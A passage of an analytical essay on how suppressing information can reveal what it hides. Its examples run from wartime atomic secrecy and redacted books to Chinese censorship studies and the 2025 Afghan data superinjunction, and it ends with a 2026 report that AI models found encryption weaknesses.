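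Flyorov noticed the gap because he knew the subject and what the journals used to print about it. A reader can notice within weeks that papers on a busy subject have stopped, but may need a year or more to be sure about a slow one. If, to take an invented example, journals had carried an average of four fission papers a month, arriving at random, a month with none would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. For a subject averaging one paper every two months, half a year with none would still happen by chance about 5% of the time.

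A gap that isn't due to chance may still have causes other than secrecy. Physicists might have moved to radar work, or the mail might have lost some issues. Suppose an outsider gives a secret bomb project a 20% chance, and thinks the papers would vanish 90% of the time if there were a project and 30% of the time if there were not. Their disappearance then raises the estimate only to 43%. But if papers on other branches of physics are still arriving, the war in general is a poor explanation. If that lowers the 30% to 5%, the estimate rises to 82%.

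The lack of response to Flyorov's own discovery was harder to interpret. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a claim that American scientists' silence about the Soviet paper helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. Ptak then offers another reason for the silence: Stalin had just signed a pact with Hitler.

It is hard to say how much difference Flyorov's inference made, because the Soviet government also had spies whose reports could confirm what he had only deduced. A gap in the journals can show that somebody is hiding a subject, but it reveals almost nothing about how far the work has progressed. The same gap seems to have helped Germany much less.

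### Newspapers and radar

American newspapers also published less about atomic research. In August 1941 the *New York Times* reported a complaint from the president of the National Association of Science Writers that "no scientist dares discuss what he is doing" on uranium. Between the attack on Pearl Harbor that December and 1944, the paper used the phrase "uranium atom" only once, in a review of the year. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017), an article on wartime fiction and the censors, notes that the *Times* mentioned a racehorse named Atom Smasher five times and actual atom smashers four times.

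A searchable archive makes such a count easy today. In 1943 an enemy analyst would have needed a long run of back issues and a reason to search them for mentions of uranium. The silence was also incomplete. Staff of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, had listed 77 breaches of the censors' request by September 1944.

Radar produced a stronger reaction, because journalists already knew about the subject they were forbidden to write about. The army and navy banned all publicity about it, although magazines and newspapers had covered it widely before the war and the enemy had radar too. Reporters concluded that radar must be newsworthy if the military was trying so hard to hide it. Sweeney calls this a "boomerang effect" in *Secrets of Victory*, a history of American press censorship in the Second World War. Byron Price, who directed the Office of Censorship, spent much of the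 war trying to get the ban relaxed.

His office had learned about the atomic project in March 1943, when the army asked for a complete news blackout on two huge construction sites in Tennessee and Washington State. Nathaniel Howard, who headed the office's press division, replied that nobody could hide projects employing thousands of people, and that trying to would arouse journalists' curiosity. He suggested confidentially reminding editors in those two states of the existing rule on secret weapons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, objected that Howard's draft revealed "entirely too much".

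A letter sent only to editors in two states would have shown them where the secret was. In June, officials agreed on a nationwide request that included a list of elements and decoys. It hid the places but named the subject. The head of army intelligence whistled when Howard estimated how many people would see the request, which went to about 13,000 newspapers and every radio station.

Readers can infer least from silence when they have no earlier record to compare it with. Late in World War II, Japan released balloons carrying bombs to drift across the Pacific, and the US Office of Censorship asked the press not to report any landings. American newspapers had never reported on such weapons, so Japanese planners could not tell whether editors were suppressing the news or had none to print. They kept spending money on the balloons for six months.

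### What John Campbell told the army

The best-known argument that stopping publication on a subject can be a tip-off comes from John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. In the March 1944 issue, he printed "Deadline", Cleve Cartmill's story about an agent sent behind enemy lines to destroy an atomic bomb. Campbell had supplied the technical passages himself in letters that began in August 1943.

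On 8 March Arthur Riley of the army's Counter-Intelligence Corps arrived unannounced at Campbell's office. Later retellings often call him an FBI agent. The investigators also questioned an engineer and a writer who had recently had lunch with Campbell. One called the story "utterly fantastic" and the other "quite accurate", but both said its science was public. In California another agent recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his letter carrier ask him about the story. Cartmill boasted that nobody had given him any scientific facts, then in May handed over his correspondence with Campbell.

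W. B. Parsons, an intelligence officer at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, accepted that the information might be public but objected to seeing it gathered in one convenient place, which is the mosaic argument. Campbell received a stern letter telling him to comply with the censors' request.

It is uncertain how Campbell answered. The *New Yorker* interviewed him in August 1945. Its report, as quoted by a contributor to the online thread *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, says he had answered a censorship notice by writing that atomic bombs had been the magazine's stock in trade for years, and that it would look suspicious if his writers suddenly dropped them. The report adds, "The Army thought so, too." It does not mention "Deadline". By April 1946 a fan magazine, the Scientifictionist (1946), had connected the argument with the investigation and said Campbell had convinced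 the army that suppression would be a "deadly tip-off to the enemy". A decade later Campbell told two Harvard student journalists that he had made the argument to FBI agents. The absence of atomic explosions, he recalled in Bingham and Neuman (1956), *Science Fiction Does Not Mean Spaceship Cowboys*, "would be more noticeable than their continued inclusion".

All these versions seem to come from Campbell. *The New York Review of Science Fiction* found no record of his reply and no more atomic war stories over the following year, which suggests that he either lost the argument or never made it so boldly. But the *New Yorker* reported in August 1945 that he was running a series about life after an atomic war. He had presumably bought some of those stories before Hiroshima, so the subject had returned by then, if it had ever fully disappeared.

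The argument could be sound even if the anecdote isn't true. *Astounding* had a clear baseline, since its readers were used to titles such as "Atomic Fire" and "The Atom Smasher", according to a book extract on the history site Bunk. If half the issues had contained an atomic story, four in a row without one would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and a year without one almost never. But to notice the gap, a foreign agent would have had to read the magazine regularly, keep count and take it seriously. Campbell could also have hidden a stop by cutting back gradually, to one such story every few months and then fewer.

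An article published in the same month suggests that a gap reveals little unless someone is watching for it. On 13 March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a columnist's piece about a mysterious guarded town in New Mexico. It named Los Alamos, identified the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and repeated local talk of huge explosions. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, sees no sign that Germany or Japan did much with it. Groves considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. He also stopped any follow-up stories, but nobody was expecting them, so nobody could notice that they were missing.

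Investigating a publication could itself reveal that there was a secret. At the University of Chicago, military intelligence officers summoned Abe Krash, the editor of the student newspaper, over a profile of the physicist Arthur Compton and told him that it could alert enemy agents to military research in the city. Krash recalled for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* that he thought this preposterous, because anyone could see famous physicists having lunch in the university dining hall. But the officers had confirmed to a student without a clearance that there was military research to hide. Riley's visit also gave Campbell, within weeks of the story going on sale, better evidence of such research than a foreign reader could have got from the magazine.

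### Comparing two editions

A reader with two versions of a text can compare them to see exactly what someone removed, without a record of what normally appears. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of its atomic project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The army printed about 1,000 copies in August 1945, and Princeton University Press published a tidier edition in September. The new edition left out one sentence, which said that an unforeseen effect had very nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from operating.

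Groves had considered the point a borderline secret while Smyth was writing. The Princeton edition still discussed the effect in general, so its readers could think the problem was theoretical. Wellerstein (2016) explains in *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report* that the Russian translation claimed to follow the Princeton edition but contained the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948. He concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had screened the report in great detail, and that the Soviets had most likely noticed references the Americans had hoped nobody would notice.

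The translation proves that somebody in Moscow had both editions, but it is weaker evidence that they had noticed the cut. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's article quoted a history of the early Soviet bomb project, according to which the translation was complete by the middle of November 1945. Translators working that quickly could have started from the August printing, checked their text against the September one, and left the sentence in because they never noticed it was gone. Kramish's reading is still plausible, since the Soviet bomb project controlled the publication and had good reason to look closely.

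The other reader, Gene Dannen, compared several copies and found the sentence in the British edition of 1945 and in an American government reprint of 1947. Despite the cut, anyone who could buy the British edition could read the sentence. A reader who noticed the cut could also infer that American officials regretted this one sentence out of the whole book.

Two editions can also differ for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Most of the changes between the two printings of the Smyth Report were cosmetic and reflected Princeton's house style, such as giving scientists' full names instead of their initials. A reader who attributed every change to a censor would have been wrong about most of them.

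### A book printed with its blanks

When Alfred A. Knopf published Victor Marchetti and John Marks's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence* in 1974, it used bold type for passages the CIA had first wanted deleted and then allowed, and left blanks for the 168 deletions that remained. According to Marchetti and Marks, the agency dropped 171 of the 339 deletions it first demanded because officials knew the two men would contest every one in court and did not want to look foolish. One of the disputed facts was that Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had mispronounced the name of the Malagasy Republic at a meeting.

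The bold type showed readers some of the censor's mistakes. Because half of the original deletions had proved harmless enough to print, readers had reason to doubt the remaining blanks, though less reason than that proportion suggests, since the CIA had kept the items it was most willing to defend. According to the publisher's note in *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, a federal judge had cleared 140 more passages and parts of two others, but Knopf could not yet print them because of appeals. The judge had upheld the other 26 deletions in full, about 8% of the original 339. That percentage is a poor estimate of how many were sensitive, because the judge had asked whether the CIA could prove that it had classified each item, and the appeals court later thought he had demanded too much proof.

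In 1977 the authors' lawyer asked the government to review the 168 blanks in *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. In a CIA memorandum of the same title, Fendig (1977) told each division to check whether its items were still classified and whether an official source had since disclosed them. The Latin America Division ruled on 19 passages. It found that eleven were no longer secret, nine about Chile and two about Cuba, citing Senate investigations that had made the information public. It kept seven classified, including two on a case in Mexico that neither government had ever acknowledged, and called one on Bolivia and Brazil a "problem area".

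Anyone reading the book beside the Senate's published hearings could therefore have filled in some of the blanks on Chile, since the surrounding text showed what they were about. Other blanks were much harder to fill in. Four of them, spread over 280 pages of the manuscript, concerned Fairways Corporation, a company the CIA secretly sponsored, and readers had no way to see that the four belonged together. Even CIA staff were unsure in 1977 whether a former director had half admitted to a television reporter in 1975 that the agency was connected to Fairways.

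Marchetti told the newsletter Full Disclosure in 1986 that the government had released more of the deleted passages, which appeared in new printings in about 1979 and after 1983. Each printing let readers check their earlier guesses about the cuts and see a little more of how the CIA chose what to remove.

### The first printing of *Operation Dark Heart*

In 2010 the Pentagon tried to remove from circulation the first, fuller version of *Operation Dark Heart*, a memoir of intelligence work in Afghanistan by Anthony Shaffer, a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. Army reviewers had cleared the manuscript, but the Defense Intelligence Agency objected after St. Martin's Press had printed it. The Pentagon bought about 9,500 copies for roughly $47,000 and destroyed them in September. St. Martin's then published a second version with the disputed passages blacked out.

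Review copies of the first printing had already gone out. Reporters and the Federation of American Scientists obtained some and compared the two versions. One of the cuts removed "the Fort", a nickname for the National Security Agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Another removed the fact that Shaffer's cover name came from a John Wayne film.

By destroying the books, the Pentagon greatly increased interest in the few that survived. The redacted second edition was a less consistent guide to what was sensitive. A reader with both versions could look up each blacked-out passage in the first to see what officials considered secret. But the reviewers had even blacked out a film title, which shows that they applied the label very widely, so a bar over something unfamiliar was only modest evidence that it mattered. Without the second edition, readers of the surviving copies would have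 had about 300 pages of war stories and no sign of which details officials minded.

A single version of a document can be enough to identify a deleted word, because the blacked-out space shows how wide the word was. In 2004 the cryptographer David Naccache and Claire Whelan, a graduate student in Dublin, studied one blacked-out word in a declassified intelligence briefing given to President George W. Bush in August 2001. They identified the typeface and found about 1,500 dictionary words that would fit the space exactly. Only a handful could follow "an" and describe an intelligence service, and from these they chose "Egyptian".

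The method worked because the missing item was one common word in an otherwise readable sentence. It would be close to useless for a missing paragraph. Even for a single word it can mislead, because a code name or an unusual surname may not be in any dictionary, and the analyst would then choose the wrong word that fits best.

### Blurred places on a map

An outsider who has many cuts can look for what they have in common. In December 2018 Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists published *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*, about the Russian company Yandex, whose maps blurred particular sites in Israel and Turkey but left their surroundings sharp. Korda found more than 300 blurred sites, including air bases, ports, bunkers and some unremarkable buildings in cities. The edge of each blur showed the site's location and often its outline, and other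 companies' pictures of the same place were easy to find online.

The blurring revealed little about large bases. Runways are easy to see in satellite images, and Incirlik in Turkey was already publicly known as a NATO air base. Blurring revealed more about ordinary-looking buildings in cities, where it was the only visible sign that someone considered the site sensitive. The full set of blurs was stronger evidence than any single one, because an analyst who found that nearly all the recognizable blurred sites were military could reasonably guess that the unrecognizable ones were too.

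American companies had treated Israel differently. A 1996 law barred them from selling sharper images of the country than were commercially available elsewhere, and in practice they showed all of Israel at low resolution until the US government relaxed the limit in 2020. Farms and air bases looked equally blurry, so the low resolution didn't reveal which sites were sensitive. But it also deprived archaeologists and others of clear images for ordinary purposes.

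### Deleted posts in China

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used the same idea on a far larger scale in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Chinese social media companies delete posts that they think the authorities would object to, often within a day. The researchers' software collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 sites in the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, and later checked which had been deleted. This gave the researchers a copy of every deleted post and many surviving posts to compare them with.

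They sorted the posts into 85 topics and looked for sudden bursts of discussion. Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall. By the researchers' measurements, critical posts were not deleted more often than supportive ones, which suggests that the censors' main aim was not to protect leaders from criticism. Deletions rose sharply during bursts about events that might bring people into the streets, whichever side the posts took. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, a false rumour that iodized salt protected against radiation sent crowds to the shops. The rumour had little to do with politics, but censors deleted many of the posts about it.

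No Chinese official had announced this policy, and the researchers inferred it from the difference between the two rates. They tested the inference in a second study, published in *Science* in 2014, by writing their own posts, submitting them to 100 sites and recording which ones survived. The posts about collective action again disappeared more often. The experiment also showed that many sites automatically hold back posts for review before anybody can read them. The first study could not have detected this, because researchers who collect only published posts miss any that were stopped earlier.

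Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky raised a more serious objection in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019). The government sometimes invites public comment on a proposed policy, and people respond with complaints. Many of the critical posts that survived in 2011 came from such discussions. When Gueorguiev and Malesky excluded these posts, they found that criticism did make deletion more likely. If they are right, the original study's conclusion holds for criticism the government had asked for, but not for criticism in general.

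Private companies also do most of the deleting, which makes the pattern of deletions harder to interpret. A firm that fears losing its licence may remove more than the authorities want, while a firm that needs users may remove less. The pattern is therefore evidence of the companies' fears as well as the state's aims. In this respect the researchers had a harder task than Korda, who could check many of the blurred sites against known military bases.

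### Software that predicts classification

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Renato Rocha Souza, Flavio Codeço Coelho, Rohan Shah and Matthew Connelly trained software to find patterns in what the US government classified. They used nearly a million declassified State Department cables from the 1970s, each with its original marking. Features associated with classification included discussion of international negotiations and military operations, and messages between senior officials. The software identified 90% of the classified cables while wrongly flagging fewer than 11% of the others.

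These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 8, close to that of the careful censor in the first section. The chance that a flagged cable is classified also depends on how common classified cables are. It is about 48% if one cable in ten is classified, and below 8% if one in a hundred is.

The researchers also read some of the cables the software got wrong and found harmless ones that officials had classified and sensitive ones that officials had left unclassified. Some of the software's apparent errors therefore came from officials' inconsistent marking. Any software trained on officials' markings learns what they tend to mark, including their bad habits, and its predictions do not show that a fact is dangerous or even true.

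The government had not released the most sensitive cables, so the software learned from secrets that officials no longer thought worth keeping. Its success rate on the withheld cables could be much lower, and nobody outside the government can measure it. The training cables are also decades old, and a subject that was routine in 1975 may be closely guarded now.

Connelly and his colleagues wanted to help officials mark documents more consistently and release old ones faster. The State Department has since tested software of this kind in reviewing its own cables. A program that did the job well would contain much of what is in a classification guide. Although that information would be hard to read directly, an outsider with a copy of the program could submit invented sentences and see which ones it flagged, so the department would have to protect the program as carefully as the guides.

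## Secrets that held, and what confirmation cost

Most of the cases so far, from the *Progressive* lawsuit to the blurred air bases, are poor evidence of how often suppression backfires. Historians know about them because somebody noticed something. When officials hide a fact and nobody notices, there is no lawsuit or headline, and often no file that anyone will read for decades, so the famous cases are mostly failures.

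### How the failures get counted

Suppose officials act to hide 1,000 items, and in 20 cases the act itself reveals something useful to outsiders. All 20 become public. The other 980 acts work, and historians eventually learn of about 20 of them through declassified files. A historian who lists every known case will have about 40, and about half will be failures, although the true failure rate is 2%.

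She could correct for this if she knew that her list included only about one in fifty successes, but she has no way to find that out. If she guessed that it included a fifth of them, she would estimate 100 successes and a failure rate of 17%.

The historian's list can also miss failures, because a foreign laboratory that learns something from a clumsy deletion has good reason to keep quiet about it. If 30 of the 980 apparent successes were really failures of this kind, the failure rate would be 5%.

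The known cases show how suppressing information can confirm that it is sensitive, but not how often this happens. Looking at secrets that held partly fills this gap, but they are also a biased sample, because the public knows only the ones that somebody later released or rediscovered.

### A measurement that nobody published

The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep nuclear research secret before almost anyone else saw a need to. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history of the physicists' self-censorship, describes how a secretary at Columbia University opened a telegram by mistake in January 1939, and Szilard heard that it described the French physicist Frédéric Joliot's experiments as secret. He had little doubt that only work on uranium fission could be so important. Joliot's group was indeed working on fission, but the telegram was poor evidence of it, because Joliot started those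 experiments only in late January and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about.

That spring Szilard and his friends asked laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to send papers to journals as usual but delay publication. Leading British physicists agreed. The French refused and published, partly because they did not believe every rival would comply.

In the spring of 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that carbon would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard again argued for silence, and this time the Columbia group withheld the measurement. An outsider could notice, as Georgy Flyorov did in the Soviet Union, that papers on fission had stopped, but could not tell from their absence that one of the missing papers was about carbon.

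In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen found that German graphite absorbed so many neutrons that Bothe thought carbon hardly usable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, gives the usual account that Bothe's faulty result led Germany to drop graphite as a moderator. If that is right, the Columbia paper could have corrected him, and withholding it did Germany great harm.

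Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found that Bothe and Fermi had used the same wrong value for one property of carbon, which threw off both sets of results by about 20%. After correction, the German graphite still absorbed about 40% more neutrons than the worst American sample they list and nearly twice as many as the best. American manufacturers had an unusually pure raw material, and German imports of American supplies had stopped in January 1940. On this view Bothe was right to reject the graphite he had, although he mistakenly blamed the carbon instead of impurities. Much of the usual story comes from Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German project, who blamed Bothe more freely as the years passed.

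Germany would still have learned from an American paper that purer graphite was worth looking for. Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that pure carbon would absorb few neutrons, but Bothe's experiment seemed to refute him, and the paper would have supported the prediction. But Germany would then have had to make such graphite by the ton, and a Siemens manager claimed after the war only that his firm could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. The secret held, but if Park and colleagues are right, it probably hindered Germany much less than the usual account implies.

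### Two secrets in cryptography

In 1970 a Pentagon task force on secrecy, which Morland quotes, doubted that classified information would "remain secure for periods as long as five years". The same year James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote two papers on what became public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson soon found practical methods. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, the Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman knew nothing of this work when they introduced the idea publicly in 1976. Public-key cryptography now protects much internet traffic.

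Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) reported that GCHQ claimed its share of the credit on 1 December 1997, in a paper by Ellis, who had died a few days earlier. A later director released Ellis's two original papers alongside a speech on encryption, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

GCHQ had two secrets, the idea of public-key cryptography and the fact that it had thought of the idea first. Academics worked out the first for themselves after about six years. If GCHQ had asked Diffie and Hellman to withdraw their paper, GCHQ would have revealed to them that the idea was sound and that an intelligence service valued it. It kept the second secret for 27 years, until it chose to publish the history. An agency has less reason to publish a discovery that it wasted or that would embarrass it, so secrets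 like that are probably missing from the record.

The second case is the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM designed in the 1970s and the US government adopted in 1977 for general use. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons behind its design. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, says the team knew by 1974 of a powerful general method for breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened the standard against it. After talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), they concluded that publishing their reasons would reveal the method and weaken an American advantage. The method became public in about 1990, through the work of Sean Murphy and of Eli Biham and Adi Shamir.

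Unlike the missing graphite paper, this omission was visible. Anyone who read the standard could see that its designers had chosen its components carefully and would not say why. They were hiding a strength. Many people realized that the unexplained choices mattered, but suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the government read messages. Officials would have kept quiet in either case, so their silence could not show which explanation was right. Some researchers worked out several of the design rules from the published algorithm, but the method behind them stayed out of the open literature for about sixteen years.

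Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel the suspicion, so he is not a neutral witness. But outsiders could check his main claim, because the attack they eventually published needed so much data that it was impractical against the standard. Other designers had not been warned about this kind of attack, and in 1988 and 1990 researchers used related methods to attack versions of a cipher from the Japanese company NTT.

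Only a few people kept each of these secrets. Coppersmith names ten developers, besides some consultants, and the accounts of GCHQ's work name three mathematicians. Nobody had to brief newspaper editors, as the CIA did over the *Glomar Explorer*. The keepers were also withholding their own work, whereas in the *Progressive* case the government had to act publicly against a text that someone else had written and was ready to print. Three cases can't prove that these features made the difference, and small groups sometimes leak. But the cases suggest that the main risk to the cryptographic secrets was that other people would have the same idea. An official can do little about that without showing the other person that the idea is good.

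### Blocking ordinary readers

Research on Chinese internet censorship avoids some of the selection problem because researchers can count both the people a block stopped and those who got around it. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied the Chinese government's block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. They collected posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone still posting from there needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer abroad.

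The number of daily users in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% stayed. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600%, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Blocked pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia received about 160,000 extra views that day, and by the next day readers were reading pages about Chinese leaders and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

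Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. People who missed Instagram got VPNs, which also opened other blocked sites. This differs from an attention effect or confirmation because the block did not make Instagram more popular or show that anything on it was true. The researchers expect a gateway effect only when a block is sudden, the lost service is hard to replace, and the authorities seldom punish evasion. China had throttled Google for years before blocking it outright in 2014, which may have led users to leave gradually without giving them a reason to install a VPN. VPNs became harder to use within months of the Instagram block, though the researchers could not tell whether that was a response.

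The estimate that perhaps 8 to 16 million people stayed is rough, because people who tag their location are a small and unrepresentative minority. The app rankings and Wikipedia figures don't depend on those tags and support the same conclusion. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic also drove people to evade censorship, so an urgent need for news can have a similar effect without a new block.

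A field experiment found much less demand for forbidden material. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019), Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already used tools for evading censorship and randomly offered about two thirds of the rest free use of such a tool for eighteen months. Some students also received newsletters about foreign news sites, followed by quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

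Only 55% of the students who got free access without encouragement activated the tool, while 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service at the same time activated their account. Among students who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. The newsletters alone changed little. The quizzes raised reading of the *Times* to 5.6 minutes a week, and students kept reading after the payments stopped. About 23% of the encouraged group later paid to renew their access. Chen and Yang conclude that demand had been low largely because students underestimated what they were missing.

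If so, a censor benefits when readers don't know that the hidden material is worth having, and a conspicuous block could alert them to its value. One finding in the study supports this. Students who realized that the authorities had blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 over its coverage of Chinese leaders spent significantly more time on it. The draft mentions this finding only briefly and does not show whether the students thought the reporting must be true or were merely curious.

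The students were mostly from an elite university, and about a quarter of participants dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates whether or not they had received the tool. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that most people do not seek out what a government hides. That helps a censor worried about crowds much more than it helps an official worried about one capable laboratory.

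### Hydrogen bombs after 1979

The government's witnesses in the *Progressive* case said that Howard Morland's article could help more countries get hydrogen bombs. Five countries had them in 1979: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Morland, who as a defendant has an interest in the matter, wrote 24 years later that there were still only five acknowledged thermonuclear powers and that the witnesses had been proved wrong.

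His count left out India's disputed claim, made in May 1998, that one of its underground tests had been thermonuclear. Foreign seismologists doubted that the test had fully worked, and in 2009 a senior scientist from the Indian programme said the same. North Korea claimed hydrogen bomb tests in January 2016 and September 2017. Outside experts mostly rejected the first claim and took the second far more seriously because the explosion was much larger. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but did not claim a hydrogen bomb, and Israel does not discuss its arsenal. Hans Bethe had worried about South Africa, which dismantled the simpler bombs it had built, and Argentina, which never built any.

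No public evidence links the article to the Indian or the North Korean programme, but that is weak reassurance, because neither government would be likely to credit an American magazine. The time each country took to get from its first atomic test to a thermonuclear one is more informative. China took under three years and France eight and a half, both without the article. India took 24 years to claim a thermonuclear test, 19 of them after the article appeared, and North Korea took about ten. The countries that could have read Morland were slower, but they also differed from China and France in money, materials and motive. The range is too wide to detect a saving of a year or two. By North Korea's time, much more than Morland's article was in print, including the official confirmations from his own case.

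Morland recalls that the physicist Freeman Dyson at first told him that "millions of people would suffer" because of the article. Dyson retracted this in a 1984 book and argued that publication had helped to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by taking the mystery and glory out of designing them. Nuclear tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea have since weakened that argument. The article's effect on the spread of hydrogen bombs, in either direction, is too small or too well hidden to find in the record.

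### The influenza papers

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists predicted a similar dispute over biology. It came in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each reported that an altered form of H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human influenza. On 20 December the US government, advised by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, publicly asked both journals to print the conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the work.

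Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference in September, so the request did not reveal it. But the request did show that experts who had read the full papers thought the methods would work for others, and which parts they considered dangerous. It also drew worldwide news coverage, which reached many people who could not have used the methods.

The plan to omit details was hard to carry out because public health researchers needed the full papers, and no system existed for sharing them with only selected readers. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, mostly of influenza specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

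Because the full texts came out within about six months, the request gave a hostile reader little more than advance notice of which papers to watch for. Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak or an attack to either paper. The larger burden fell on scientists, who paused this kind of research for about a year. The board also became involved only after editors, reviewers and a conference audience knew of the work. If someone had reviewed the experiments before they began, a decision to withhold the details could have gone unnoticed, as the Columbia measurement did.

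### The leaked Afghan list

In February 2022 someone at the British Ministry of Defence mistakenly released a file with 33,000 lines of personal data. It covered about 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, saying that their work with the British put them at risk from the Taliban. It also included details of their families. The ministry found out on 14 August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted the details of ten people in the file.

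On 1 September a High Court judge, Mr Justice Knowles, granted a superinjunction, an order that stopped everyone from reporting the leak or mentioning the order itself. The Independent reports that the judge offered this unprecedented version himself. It was meant to last four months but lasted almost two years, according to RTÉ. Meanwhile the government set up a secret scheme that will have brought about 6,900 people to Britain by the time it closes.

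The government had a serious case for the order. According to *High Court discharges super injunction in Afghan data breach case*, a note by the law firm CMS, the court relied on ministry assessments that disclosure could lead to Taliban reprisals. Human Rights Watch had documented the killing or disappearance of more than 100 former members of the Afghan security forces in the months after the Taliban took power in 2021. If the Taliban did not know about the file, they would not look for it, and each month of secrecy gave the ministry time to move people out. By May 2025, more than 16,000 people affected by the leak had reached Britain through the schemes.

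At the start of 2025 the new defence secretary, John Healey, asked Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, to review the policy (House of Commons statement, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Rimmer's *The Independent Policy Review* (2025) found little evidence that the Taliban intended a campaign of retribution. The Taliban had also inherited the old government's payroll, medical and biometric records, so they were unlikely to learn much from the file, which Rimmer described as a "piece of a puzzle" rather than a "smoking gun".

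Rimmer then wrote that it was "possible that HMG has inadvertently added more value to the dataset" (HMG is His Majesty's Government) by "establishing a bespoke scheme" for relocation and "through the use of an unprecedented super-injunction". He thought the Taliban would probably want the file, if they did not already have it, "given the unprecedented efforts HMG have gone to protect it".

A secret order can add value to the information it protects only once people learn of it, and this secret was already getting out. The ministry came to think that some people aligned with the Taliban might know of a dataset, and someone who had obtained part of it tried to blackmail the government. A law firm was preparing claims for 667 people who believed the leak had affected them, 154 of them in Afghanistan. Rimmer took this as a sign that people knew about a leak, not that the file was circulating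 widely. He expected much of the added value to come later, when the public learned the scheme's cost and scale and concluded that the file must be worth far more than he judged it to be.

Rimmer offered this as an opinion about what was possible, not a measurement. He also expected any publicity to make the Taliban more interested in the file, so he could not separate the effect of the order from that of the news. Without the order, the news would have come in 2023, when more of the people named were still in Afghanistan. Rimmer relied largely on interviews and often on anecdotes, and he would not rule out that the file put some people in more danger.

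The order also did harm that did not depend on the Taliban. Rimmer noted that it had kept Parliament and the press from examining the scheme. Outsiders who might have challenged a 2023 ministry assessment did not know it existed, so it went on shaping policy while the danger it described was, in Rimmer's view, diminishing. Mr Justice Chamberlain lifted the order on 15 July 2025, and from that day the Taliban could read about the leak, the order and the relocation scheme together.

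## The December 2026 warning that named no algorithm

British and American cryptographers in the 1970s kept their secrets until somebody else had the same ideas. By the autumn of 2026, AI models could produce such ideas too, and Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet and told the US government. The government then had to persuade people to stop using the weak encryption without saying which kind it was.

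### Three families of encryption

An encryption algorithm is a procedure, usually a published one, that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The December warning concerned public-key algorithms, which GCHQ was the first to invent. They protect messages between strangers and let a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. Each is safe only as long as nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time.

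RSA, which dates from 1978, depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve methods depend on a different problem and need much shorter keys. The two most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, work with numbers 256 binary digits long, and P-384 is larger. A big enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve methods, so in 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, released the first standards for post-quantum methods. The two main ones rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

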